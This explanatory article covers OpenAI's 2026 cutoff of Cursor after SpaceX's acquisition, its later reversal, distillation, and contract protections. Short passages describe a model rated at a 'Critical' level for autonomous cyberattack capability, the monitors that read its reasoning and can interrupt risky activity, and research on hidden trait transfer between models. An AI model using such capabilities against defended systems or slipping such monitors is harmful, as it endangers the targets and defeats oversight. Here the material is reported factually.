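# OpenAI's reversal on Cursor: why its models stay in SpaceX's Grok Build

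## What is Grok Build, and why does it carry OpenAI's models?

Grok Build is an AI coding tool, a program in which software developers write code and hand parts of the work to AI models. It belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company. It was called Cursor until 30 November 2026. The San Francisco startup Anysphere created it, and SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026 for $60 billion in stock.

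Users of Grok Build, formerly Cursor, choose which model does the work. They can use SpaceX's own Grok models or models from its competitors, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor, but on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models available there, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI and Grok Build (Formerly Cursor) Can Be Friends Again* (Pearl, 2026). SpaceX wants OpenAI's models because Cursor built its business on selling everyone's models, and many of its customers came for that choice.

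### One request, and who pays for it

Cursor's assistant dates from 2023. According to Verdict, it was meant to help programmers write and debug code faster. At first it mostly predicted the next few lines as the developer typed. By 2026 Cursor was describing its products as "AI teammates" that can take on real work. Such systems are usually called agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, reading and changing files and running programs until the task is finished.

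Suppose a developer picks an OpenAI model from the menu and asks it to fix a login page that crashes when the password box is empty. The editor collects material that might help, such as the open file, the error message and related code elsewhere in the project, and sends it to Cursor's servers with the request. Software there adds standing instructions and a list of permitted actions, formats everything for the chosen model, and forwards it to OpenAI through an API, which lets one company's software use another's. OpenAI runs the model and sends the output back by the same route.

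That first output is often a command to open a file or run a test. Cursor carries out the command in the developer's project, adds the result to the bundle and sends it all back to the model. After a few rounds, or a few dozen, the model returns changed code, which the developer accepts or rejects. Engineers call the software that manages this loop the harness. A good harness gets noticeably better work out of the same model. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits Cursor's harness with making the tool popular.

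According to Semafor, coders pay Cursor a monthly subscription, and the companies whose models they use get paid for the computing those coders consume. Model makers typically charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, for both input and output. An agent that sends a model a growing bundle of text thirty times can therefore cost far more than a single question.

So Cursor collects a largely fixed sum from each subscriber but pays out an amount that varies with usage. In a hypothetical example, if a developer on a $20 plan makes requests that cost $12 at OpenAI, Cursor has $8 left for everything else. If the requests cost $35, Cursor is $15 short, unless the plan caps usage or charges extra for it. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor writing about the SpaceX deal in April, noted that dependence on outside models was squeezing Cursor's margins.

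A second way to pay is own-key access, which developers call "bring your own key". The user opens an account directly with the model's maker and pastes that account's key, a long password, into the coding tool. OpenAI then bills the user at OpenAI's prices, and Cursor is not involved in the payment for that usage, though its software still prepares the request. The same developer can therefore use the same OpenAI model under two different contracts, one between OpenAI and Cursor and the other between OpenAI and the developer.

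### Suppliers that were also competitors

A choice of models is worth paying for because the ranking of models changes every few months and their prices differ widely. A developer who settles on one maker's tool has to change tools when another maker's models become better, while a Cursor user only had to change a menu setting. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, attributes part of Cursor's appeal to this apparent neutrality about whose model did the work.

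Cursor was not completely neutral, because it also offered its own model, Composer, and did not have to pay another company for the requests Composer handled. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, says Cursor launched Composer about six months before the SpaceX deal and trained it on proprietary data from its users.

Cursor's suppliers had also become its competitors. OpenAI has its own coding agent, Codex, to which developers can delegate programming tasks without using another company's tool. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Code, and Google sells coding tools too. Tunguz describes the contest as one over computing power, models and distribution, by which he means the product that developers open each morning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had all three. Cursor had distribution but depended on its competitors for most of the rest.

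When a Cursor user picked an OpenAI model, OpenAI earned a usage fee, while Cursor kept the subscription, the customer and the record of which suggestions the customer accepted. OpenAI might well have preferred to sell that person Codex. Cursor risked becoming what Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* calls a "thin wrapper" around the model makers' own tools. But breaking off would have been expensive for both sides. Semafor reports that Anthropic counted Cursor among its biggest customers, and a supplier would be reluctant to lose an account of that size. *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered a simpler solution early in 2025, when it looked into buying Cursor.

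### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

SpaceX had the opposite shortage. In February 2026 it absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, which became a unit known first as SpaceXAI and, by the end of November, as SpaceXSI. The unit had the Grok models and Colossus, a very large data center in Memphis, but it was losing developers. Tunguz found that Grok's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from nearly 6 trillion tokens a week in late 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. Many large customers bypass OpenRouter, but that is unlikely to explain a 90 percent drop.

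SpaceX and Anysphere signed an option agreement on 19 April 2026, and SpaceX announced it two days later. SpaceX could either buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' work together, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing*, describes the $10 billion as the total of breakup and service fees. Fortune (2026) found a termination fee of $1.5 billion in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing. Together, these figures imply about $8.5 billion in service fees.

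The price was high, but Cursor had already been valued at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025, Nusca reports, and by April it was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. PitchBook's analysts inferred that SpaceX was using the option as a trial period. They expected it to complete the purchase if the two companies, using Colossus, could train a coding model that rivaled Codex and Claude Code, and otherwise to pay to cancel. Tully thought a purchase highly likely in any case, given what it would cost to cancel.

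SpaceX exercised the option in June, days after its shares began trading. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice of a major event that listed American companies must file with the securities regulator, dates the merger agreement to 16 June. Anysphere's shareholders would be paid entirely in SpaceX stock. The agreement fixed Cursor's value at $60.0 billion, but the number of shares would depend on SpaceX's average closing price, weighted by trading volume, over the seven trading days before completion. At $200 a share, a little below that week's trading price as reported by Nusca (2026) in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, SpaceX would issue 300 million new shares. At $150, it would issue 400 million. SpaceX's existing shareholders therefore bore the risk of a falling share price before completion, since their stakes would shrink further.

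A SpaceX subsidiary created for the purpose merged into Anysphere, which survived as a company wholly owned by SpaceX. This kind of merger generally leaves the acquired company's contracts in force, including those with its suppliers, unless a contract lets the other party withdraw when the owner changes.

The deal closed on 14 August, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). By then the joint training had produced Grok 4.5, the first Grok model trained with Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Grok 4.6 followed in the week of the closing. In its announcement, Cursor promised customers more capable models at lower cost, thanks to SpaceX's computing power.

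Owning Cursor gives SpaceX a lasting financial reason to steer subscribers toward Grok. Semafor pointed out that when a subscriber picks Grok or one of Cursor's own models, SpaceX can keep both the subscription revenue and the money that would otherwise go to an outside supplier. But if SpaceX pushes too hard, subscribers who want OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can get them directly from those companies. SpaceX told Reuters, in a statement that Pearl relays, that it will continue to support a variety of third-party models. Buying from a competitor is not unusual in this industry. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity at Colossus from SpaceX.

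### From Cursor to Grok Build

SpaceX retired the Cursor name on 30 November 2026. Some accounts say 1 December because it was already the next morning in Beijing when 凤凰网 published its report.

Sources disagree about what happened to Cursor. The software directory AlternativeTo says in *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) that SpaceX rebranded it, while Pearl writes that SpaceX folded the app into Grok Build. The confusion arises because a product called Grok Build already existed. xAI launched it earlier in 2026 as its first dedicated coding agent, at first only for subscribers paying $300 a month, according to JBizNews' *Musk's xAI Launches Grok Build, Targeting Anthropic's Claude in AI Coding Race*. In June, The Stack still described it as in beta, and SpaceX's statement on the merger that month listed Cursor and Grok Build separately as places where the jointly trained model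 would appear.

According to *Cursor Is Now Grok Build as SpaceX Retires the $60B Code Editor's Name* (Faisal, 2026), the Cursor desktop app became the Grok Build desktop app, so "renamed" is the better word for the editor that Cursor's customers use. The older Grok Build, a tool that developers run by typing commands in a terminal, became the desktop app's companion and now runs on Cursor's harness. AlternativeTo's description of the harness matches this account.

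Little had to change for existing users on the day of the renaming. The editor, saved agent sessions and third-party models continued to work, and the Cursor logo stayed. SpaceX advertised a rewrite that was three to ten times faster, but 凤凰网 reported in more detail that the core of the work was in the window for managing agents, where responsiveness improved threefold. AlternativeTo, however, listed OpenAI's models as only temporarily available, with no end date announced. The new agreement came two days after the renaming.

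Business Insider reported scepticism about the new name, and Pearl sums up the reaction as "puzzlement and derision" from some people in the business. The scepticism is understandable, because developers had chosen Cursor for themselves, whereas Grok models had, in Semafor's words, "historically underperformed" on coding. Ehsan's point about neutrality also applies, since a tool named after one supplier's model no longer looks neutral, whatever models it offers. In favour of the change, SpaceX now has one coding brand to sell instead of two, and sceptics of a new name often get used to it. After two days of reactions, it is too early to tell whether customers will leave over this one.

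### Musk and Altman

The commercial dispute is also a personal one between Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. Both helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Musk left its board in 2018 and launched xAI as a competitor in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable mission he had helped to fund, and in early 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, which Altman rejected. The two men have also traded insults on X, the social network Musk owns. When the lawsuit reached trial in the spring of 2026, Musk testified under oath about how xAI had used OpenAI's technology. The trial ended in May, and Musk lost. OpenAI quoted his testimony against him in August when it announced its decision on Cursor.

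## Why did OpenAI decide in August to cut Cursor off?

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. The reason it gave in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) was that it could not "be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service".

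OpenAI supported this with complaints about two other Musk companies, Twitter and xAI, and with a concern about its own next model, Astra. It was predicting how Cursor would behave under SpaceX, and its contract gave it little time to do so. It did not accuse Cursor of anything. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later reversed the decision.

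### The contract and its deadline

OpenAI said it typically uses custom contracts with large partners, both to make sure they comply with its terms and to keep the service safe when very many people use it. Its contract with Cursor was one of these, and it included a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel if the other is bought. Companies ask for such clauses because a competitor could buy their partner. Without one, OpenAI would probably have had to keep supplying Cursor on the old terms.

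As OpenAI described the clause, the sale alone allowed it to cancel, even if no one had broken the contract. The reasons in its statement were therefore an explanation to developers and did not have to hold up in court.

OpenAI could cancel only within what it called "a limited time window", whose length it did not disclose. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and OpenAI's proposed shutoff date, 12 November, is exactly 90 days later. On 28 August, OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days. That would be an odd number to write into a contract, but 90 is common. Perhaps any cancellation had to take effect within 90 days of the sale, so the maximum notice was whatever remained when OpenAI decided. In that case, each day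 OpenAI spent deciding would have shortened developers' access by a day. But 28 August was also exactly 14 days after the sale, so the contract may instead have given OpenAI two weeks to decide.

OpenAI called 12 November a proposed date, without saying what might change it. Until then, Cursor's customers would keep the OpenAI models they already had but get no new ones, and OpenAI named Astra as the new model it meant to withhold. The plan would therefore have started to hurt before November, since Cursor's customers were paying for a choice of the best models.

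IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that the cutoff applied to the models Cursor supplied, and that developers could still have used supported models through their own accounts, with their own keys.

The deadline made it risky for OpenAI to wait and see how SpaceX behaved. Once the window closed, OpenAI would need another way out of the contract if its fears proved justified, and that might have meant catching SpaceX in a breach and proving it. Giving notice was easier to undo, because the two companies could still agree to carry on if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. A cautious supplier could therefore reasonably give notice even if it thought misuse fairly unlikely.

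SpaceX had announced its option to buy Cursor in April and the merger in June, so OpenAI had at least two months to ask for new terms before the sale went through. The deadline therefore does not explain why OpenAI had no better arrangement ready. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether it had asked for new terms.

### What Twitter did

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. OpenAI said that Twitter afterwards broke the terms of a contract with OpenAI, "alongside many others", which it did not name. The web version of the statement links the word "broke" to a New York Times report of 27 April 2023.

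That report concerned a data license. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk ramps up AI efforts as he warns of pitfalls*, two people with knowledge of the matter told the Times that OpenAI had been paying Twitter about $2 million a year for data that helped it build ChatGPT. When Musk learned of the arrangement, he decided that OpenAI was paying too little and cut off its access. He had already announced the cutoff in a December 2022 tweet, quoted by Fortune (2022), but with a different emphasis. He wrote that he had just learned of OpenAI's access to Twitter's database and had "put that on pause for now" because he needed to understand more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans.

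OpenAI says Twitter breached the license, but Fox Business does not use the word "breach" in its account, and the license is not public. OpenAI has a good case if Twitter had promised the data for a fixed period and stopped delivering partway through, but a weak one if either side could end the license at will. OpenAI's complaint was about what Twitter did under Musk, who bought it more than three years before it became part of SpaceX. Some of the August coverage got this wrong, including Constantin (2026), who wrote in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that SpaceX's acquisition of Twitter was itself the breach.

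Even on OpenAI's account, the Twitter dispute is weak evidence for its stated fear that SpaceX would misuse its models. Twitter was the supplier in that dispute and OpenAI the customer, and a supplier that stops delivering is quite different from a customer that misuses what it has bought. If anything, Musk's decision in 2022 resembles OpenAI's in 2026, since both times a supplier stopped serving a customer after a change of owner. However, OpenAI had a clause that allowed it to leave, and it gave eleven weeks' notice.

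### What xAI did

The complaint about xAI is much more relevant. OpenAI said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. It linked to a Forbes report on his testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, that is, trained its own models on their outputs. OpenAI added that xAI's terms are similar to its own. If so, xAI probably expected a competitor to object.

xAI's conduct matters here because its successor, SpaceXAI, now works with Cursor on training models. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (2026) describes how Cursor, in its own announcement, traced the sale back to a training partnership with SpaceXAI that began in April. Cursor presented Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build together. When a Cursor customer used an OpenAI model, the answers passed through the software of a company that was helping to train Grok.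 Before the sale, SpaceXAI would have needed Cursor's cooperation to get at those answers. Afterwards, both belonged to SpaceX.

xAI's developers had already used competitors' models through Cursor. In January 2026 Anthropic barred them from using Claude, and it emerged that they had been relying on Cursor to write code, according to *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers. Using a competitor's model to write software differs from training on its outputs, and nothing in that account suggests that Cursor did anything wrong.

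### Is that enough to predict what Cursor would do?

Cursor's own record was a reason not to cut it off. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and said it had "enormous respect" for its team. If Cursor had stayed independent, those years would have been a far better guide to its behavior than anything that happened at Twitter or xAI.

The sale made Cursor's record a less reliable guide to the company's future behavior, because Cursor's founders no longer had final control. SpaceX could now decide what Cursor did with the data passing through it, and SpaceX had a competing model to improve. OpenAI was therefore right to consider SpaceX's record as well as Cursor's.

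But the record OpenAI presented consists of two incidents that it chose itself. Musk's companies have many contracts, and two disputes do not show how often they break them. SpaceX also had a strong reason to behave well, because it had just paid $60 billion for a tool that depended on offering models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If OpenAI had caught it misusing outputs, Anthropic and Google would have had reason to worry about theirs.

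The evidence about xAI justifies a demand for stronger protection, such as limits on who at SpaceX could see the outputs of OpenAI's models and a right to check that SpaceX respected those limits. It does not show that Cursor was likely to break its contract, and OpenAI did not quite claim that. OpenAI's claim that it could not be confident in its partner was more modest, and it was fair after Musk's testimony.

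This explanation does not easily account for the decision to leave own-key access alone. Requests made with a personal key, and the answers to them, still pass through Cursor's software. If OpenAI mainly feared that SpaceX would collect those answers, the cutoff would have reduced the opportunity without removing it. Usage would probably have fallen a good deal, though, because many subscribers would not bother to open a second account.

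OpenAI also had a commercial interest that its statement didn't mention. IDC, a market research firm, argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The stated reasons may still be true, since a company can distrust a competitor and also want its customers. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland, Gibson Dunn Steer $60 Billion SpaceX, Cursor Plan* lists OpenAI's venture fund among Cursor's investors, which gave OpenAI a small interest in not cutting Cursor off. Because SpaceX paid entirely in stock, the fund became a SpaceX shareholder if it still held its stake when the sale closed.

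### Why Astra raised the stakes

Astra gave OpenAI a reason to worry more about any partner it did not trust. Three weeks before the decision on Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in the model. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sets rules for handling models as they become more dangerous.

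A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below.

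OpenAI responded by isolating the environments in which it tested Astra, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and pausing internal work that did not yet meet its new security standards. It also set up automatic monitors that read the model's written reasoning and could interrupt risky activity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company told the US administration it would delay the release.

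In its statement on Cursor, OpenAI mentioned this only briefly, saying it had "a new level of accountability" for making sure that customers used Astra within its terms. It did not explain the connection with Cursor, but a plausible one is that when a coding tool resells a model, requests from a very large number of people arrive through one business customer. If one of those people tries to use the model to break into a hospital's network, OpenAI may need that customer's help to identify and stop them. A partner that ignores its obligations is therefore much more dangerous when the model can attack well-defended systems by itself than when it is an ordinary one.

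The concern about Astra was real. On 1 September, four days after the statement on Cursor, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Other customers faced restrictions too. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

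Astra is a less convincing reason, however, for ending the whole contract. It explains why OpenAI would keep that model from Cursor, but not why it would also withdraw older models that it considered less dangerous and sold widely. OpenAI also said it would withhold future models while the contract was still running. If the contract always allowed that, OpenAI could have withheld Astra without canceling. But the contract may have entitled Cursor to new models unless OpenAI had given notice, in which case canceling was the only way to withhold Astra. It is impossible to tell without the text of the contract.

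### The first reactions

Musk replied on X early on Saturday, "I couldn't care less," according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. He called Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, "untrustworthy" and repeated his charge that they had stolen a nonprofit. A jury had ruled against him on that charge a few months earlier because he had filed the case too late. In the remarks Shah and Kalia report, he did not answer the complaints about Twitter and xAI.

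Anthropic moved within hours to reassure Cursor's customers. Tom Brown, a co-founder, said it planned to increase the computing power for Claude models in Cursor. Anthropic had barred xAI's developers from Claude in January, but by August it had business reasons to stay on good terms with SpaceX. In May it had agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The State of AI, a site covering the industry, observed that if Anthropic cut Cursor off, it would be enforcing its terms against its own landlord. Brown's promise is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's fears were groundless. Anthropic may have trusted SpaceX more than OpenAI did, or it may have had more to lose by cutting Cursor off.

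In an early reaction, the developer Manton Reece (2026) thought the decision made some sense given the hostility between OpenAI and Musk, but he found the announcement confusing and expected it to "burn some goodwill" at a time when OpenAI was doing well with developers. Constantin doubted that OpenAI had much leverage, since Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory than Musk, who said he did not care. Truell played down the damage, saying that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, but he also recalled that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's earliest customers and had trusted its platform. He said Cursor was talking to OpenAI's team to resolve the issue.

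## What is distillation, and why did it matter here?

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers so that the first picks up some of the second's abilities. It mattered here because Musk had admitted that xAI did this with OpenAI's models, and xAI's successor was now training Grok with Cursor. OpenAI offered no evidence that anyone had trained a model on its models' answers in Cursor, but a coding tool collects unusually good material for distillation.

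### How one model learns from another

In distillation, engineers send a large number of prompts to one model, called the teacher, and save its answers. They then train another model, called the student, to give the same answers to the same prompts.

Take the login page that crashes when the password box is empty. Suppose the fault lies in this line of Python:

`if password[0] == " ":`

The line checks whether the password's first character is a space. An empty password has no first character, so the program stops with an error. Asked for a fix, the teacher puts a new line above it:

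`if not password: return "Please enter a password"`

It also writes a test that submits an empty password. One training example pairs the request and the broken code with the teacher's answer.

Before training, the student might have hidden the error message instead, which would keep the page running but leave the user stuck. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the teacher's tokens more probable. The error for each token is usually calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave it. If training raises the probability of the teacher's token from 10 percent to 80 percent, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.22. The training software adds up the errors across the answer, makes a small adjustment and moves on to the next example. One example teaches the student little beyond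 this particular line, but after many thousands of varied ones, it is more likely to check for missing input in code it has never seen.

A company that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than the text alone. A competitor that buys access usually gets little more than the text.

A model's text alone can pass on a good deal of problem-solving skill. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model. One of these smaller models solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same kind of starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

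Distillation is poor at transferring abilities that the training examples don't cover. Gudibande and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), where models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its confident style but improved little on tasks missing from their training examples. A student model trained on a thousand repaired login pages, for example, may still be bad at databases.

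Distillation can also transfer some traits unintentionally. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model favor owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student started from different underlying models, so it probably matters little when a company distills a competitor's model.

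### Why coding sessions are such good material

Someone who distills a model through an ordinary API has to invent realistic prompts and work out which answers were good. A coding tool's users write real prompts and judge the answers as part of their normal work.

In the login example, the prompt, the proposed edit and the test results would pass through Cursor's servers, and the editor could also record whether the developer kept, changed or discarded the edit. If the developer kept the new check but shortened the message to "Password required", the record would show that only the wording needed fixing. Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, an article on a site that lists AI tools, reports that the work of Cursor's more than 4 million active developers includes edits across several files and rounds of correction.

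The developer's reaction is valuable separately from the model's answer, because a company can learn from it what professionals want. It is also harder to classify, because OpenAI's service plainly produced the edit, but the developer decided to keep it. A record of that decision is of little use without the edit, so a supplier that wants to restrict training has to make clear whether the restriction covers both.

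### What Musk admitted

Musk testified about distillation on 30 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports the exchange, though perhaps not word for word. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Musk whether he knew what distillation was, and Musk replied that it meant using one AI model to train another. Savitt then asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI. Musk said that "generally all the AI companies" did, and answered "Partly" when Savitt took that as a yes.

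TechRound, citing Reuters, also quotes Musk as saying, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." Validating a model usually means checking its work, for instance by having a second model grade its answers. A company can do that without training on the second model's output, so Musk may have meant something milder than distillation. But he answered "partly" when asked about distillation, which he had just defined correctly.

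Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk admitted to distillation "to some extent". In the reported exchanges, he did not say which OpenAI models xAI had used, when it had used them, or how much they had contributed to Grok. A company could truthfully say "partly" whether it had adjusted its chatbot's tone with a few thousand answers or built much of its model's coding ability on millions of them.

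He was also talking about xAI, not Cursor. Pearl, summarizing Forbes' report on the testimony, writes that the distillation happened well before xAI became part of the company that owned Cursor. Pearl also describes distillation as legal and common in the industry, although leading labs often forbid it in their terms.

The testimony was awkward for American AI companies in general because the head of one had said under oath that his own company had done some distillation. Until then, the debate in 2026 had been about foreign companies, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an overview by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. In April, the White House science office had accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models.

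Musk admitted the conduct in the reported exchange, but OpenAI went further in August and wrote that he had admitted violating its terms. Whether the conduct broke a contract depends on what xAI had agreed to.

### What the two companies' terms forbid

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers forbids them to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services, or to let their own users do so. OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them. It also lets customers use outputs to customize OpenAI's own models through its services. Neither exception would cover training Grok.

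Under the same agreement, the customer owns the output, though the restriction still applies to it. If an OpenAI model repairs a company's login page, the company owns the repair and can sell the software that contains it, but it has promised OpenAI not to use the repair to build a competing model.

xAI imposed a similar rule on its own users. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers took effect on 10 April, less than three weeks before Musk testified. They prohibited customers from using Grok's answers "to develop models or services that compete" with xAI, and also banned "distilling model data". The business version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 May, was stricter. It barred customers from training their own models on Grok's output at all, whether or not those models would compete with Grok.

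The unit, now called SpaceXSI, kept the broad ban. Its business terms of 27 October, *Terms of Service* (2026), apply the ban to "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems", unless the customer's order form permits the training. Its acceptable use policy also prohibits helping someone else develop a competing model.

OpenAI was right in August to call xAI's terms similar to its own, and xAI's were stricter for business customers. Anthropic also forbids its customers to train competing models. If distillation is as common as Musk testified, labs routinely do to each other what they forbid their customers to do. That would weaken any moral complaint from the industry as a whole, but it would not release xAI from a promise it had made.

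The similarity does not prove a breach, though. Whether there was one depends on which terms xAI had accepted and when, and on whether the model it trained competed with OpenAI's, which seems clear if that model was Grok. Cursor, by contrast, had a custom contract. OpenAI's standard clause only suggests what that contract contained, but OpenAI probably asked at least as much of one of its largest resellers as of an ordinary business customer.

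### What Cursor and SpaceX have disclosed about their own models

Cursor's Composer models specialized in coding and had reached version 2.5 by the summer of 2026. Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 together on 8 July, five weeks before the sale closed. It was larger than the Composer models and meant for a wider range of work.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", meaning it was comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, and said it was faster and cheaper. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) also put it level with Claude Opus 4.8. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, was less favorable, noting that Grok 4.5 scored 53 percent on one software engineering test on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 70.

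Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* is the fullest public account of the model's training. Cursor wrote that the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which recorded how users worked with their code and tools. The company said the model could learn from existing software and from "developer-agent interactions".

That last phrase matters because a model writes the agent's side of such an interaction. That model could have been Cursor's own Composer or one of OpenAI's, and training Grok to reproduce an OpenAI model's output would have been distillation. Cursor did not say in the announcement which sessions it had used, or whether it had removed text written by competitors' models. It may have used only sessions with its own models, or only the developers' side, and a supplier may have given permission for more. The phrase is a good reason to ask Cursor what it used, but it is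 not evidence of misuse.

Other parts of the training depended much less on anyone else's answers. Cursor used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, software checks the result, and training strengthens whatever worked. Its engineers specified problems and ways to check the solutions, and large groups of AI agents built and tested practice environments around them. Cursor said it had to make many of the problems so hard that even the best models failed. Distillation could have helped little with those, because a teacher model that can't solve a problem has no correct solution for a student model to copy.

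Cursor did disclose one mistake in the training data, which accidentally included an earlier copy of the company's own code. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding ability. Cursor left the score out of the announcement and said it had removed the data for future models. The error had nothing to do with OpenAI, but it shows how easily unwanted material can get into a collection of this size, even when a company has good reason to keep it out. Outsiders had little else to go on because, as handyai noted, SpaceXAI did not publish a model card, the document in which laboratories usually describe how they built and tested a model.

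The joint training continued with Grok 4.7. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted toward problems that take many hours. This time there was a model card, which covered benchmark results and safeguard tests. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 percent on a newer version of CursorBench, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7 and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8. These scores don't establish where the training data came from. A student model can outperform its teacher if its developers keep only the answers that pass their tests, and a model can also outperform a competitor without being trained on any of the competitor's answers.

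### How a supplier can protect its models

A supplier usually starts with the contract, whose wording matters more when the customer belongs to a competitor. OpenAI's standard agreement makes a customer responsible for how its affiliates (companies under the same ownership) use the service. A supplier to Grok Build would also want the contract to bar anyone who trains Grok from receiving outputs from the supplier's models or records of what developers did with those outputs.

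Under OpenAI's standard terms, neither side can normally claim lost profits from the other, but a customer that breaks the usage restrictions loses that protection. Total damages are still capped at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate distillation. OpenAI can also suspend a customer that breaks the rules, which may be a more effective threat against a tool whose subscribers expect to use OpenAI's models every day.

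A contract does little to prevent accidents, as the CursorBench error suggests, but separating data helps. The tool's owner can label every output with the model that produced it, store outputs where the people training its own models can't access them, and delete them on a schedule. SpaceXSI already offers its business customers strict deletion. If they choose "zero data retention", it erases their inputs and Grok's answers within an hour of finishing a request. That protects customers from SpaceXSI. OpenAI would need SpaceX, as its customer, to accept similar rules, though probably looser ones, since developers want to reopen old sessions.

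A supplier needs an audit to find out whether the separation works. An independent auditor can examine access records and lists of training data without revealing either company's secrets to the other. OpenAI's standard agreement entitles customers to reports on OpenAI's own security but gives OpenAI no equivalent right to inspect a customer's training data, so OpenAI would have to negotiate one.

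Monitoring is easier to arrange because the supplier already sees the requests. SpaceXSI's business terms allow it to monitor how customers use its models and to block inputs or outputs without notice. If it suspects a violation, both sides must cooperate in an investigation, which can include handing over logs. Monitoring can help a supplier spot a customer that is sending huge numbers of systematic prompts. It is less useful with a coding tool, where the requests come from real developers doing ordinary work and don't show what happens to the answers afterwards. OpenAI would need SpaceX's cooperation to find that out.

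## What did OpenAI and SpaceX agree in December?

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models to SpaceX's Grok Build, with what OpenAI called stronger protections on how the tool may use them. The agreement also gave Grok Build subscribers access to the GPT-6 family, which they probably could not use through their subscriptions before. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders have had to rely on two short posts on X, an update to OpenAI's August statement, and press reports.

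### From September to the November deadline

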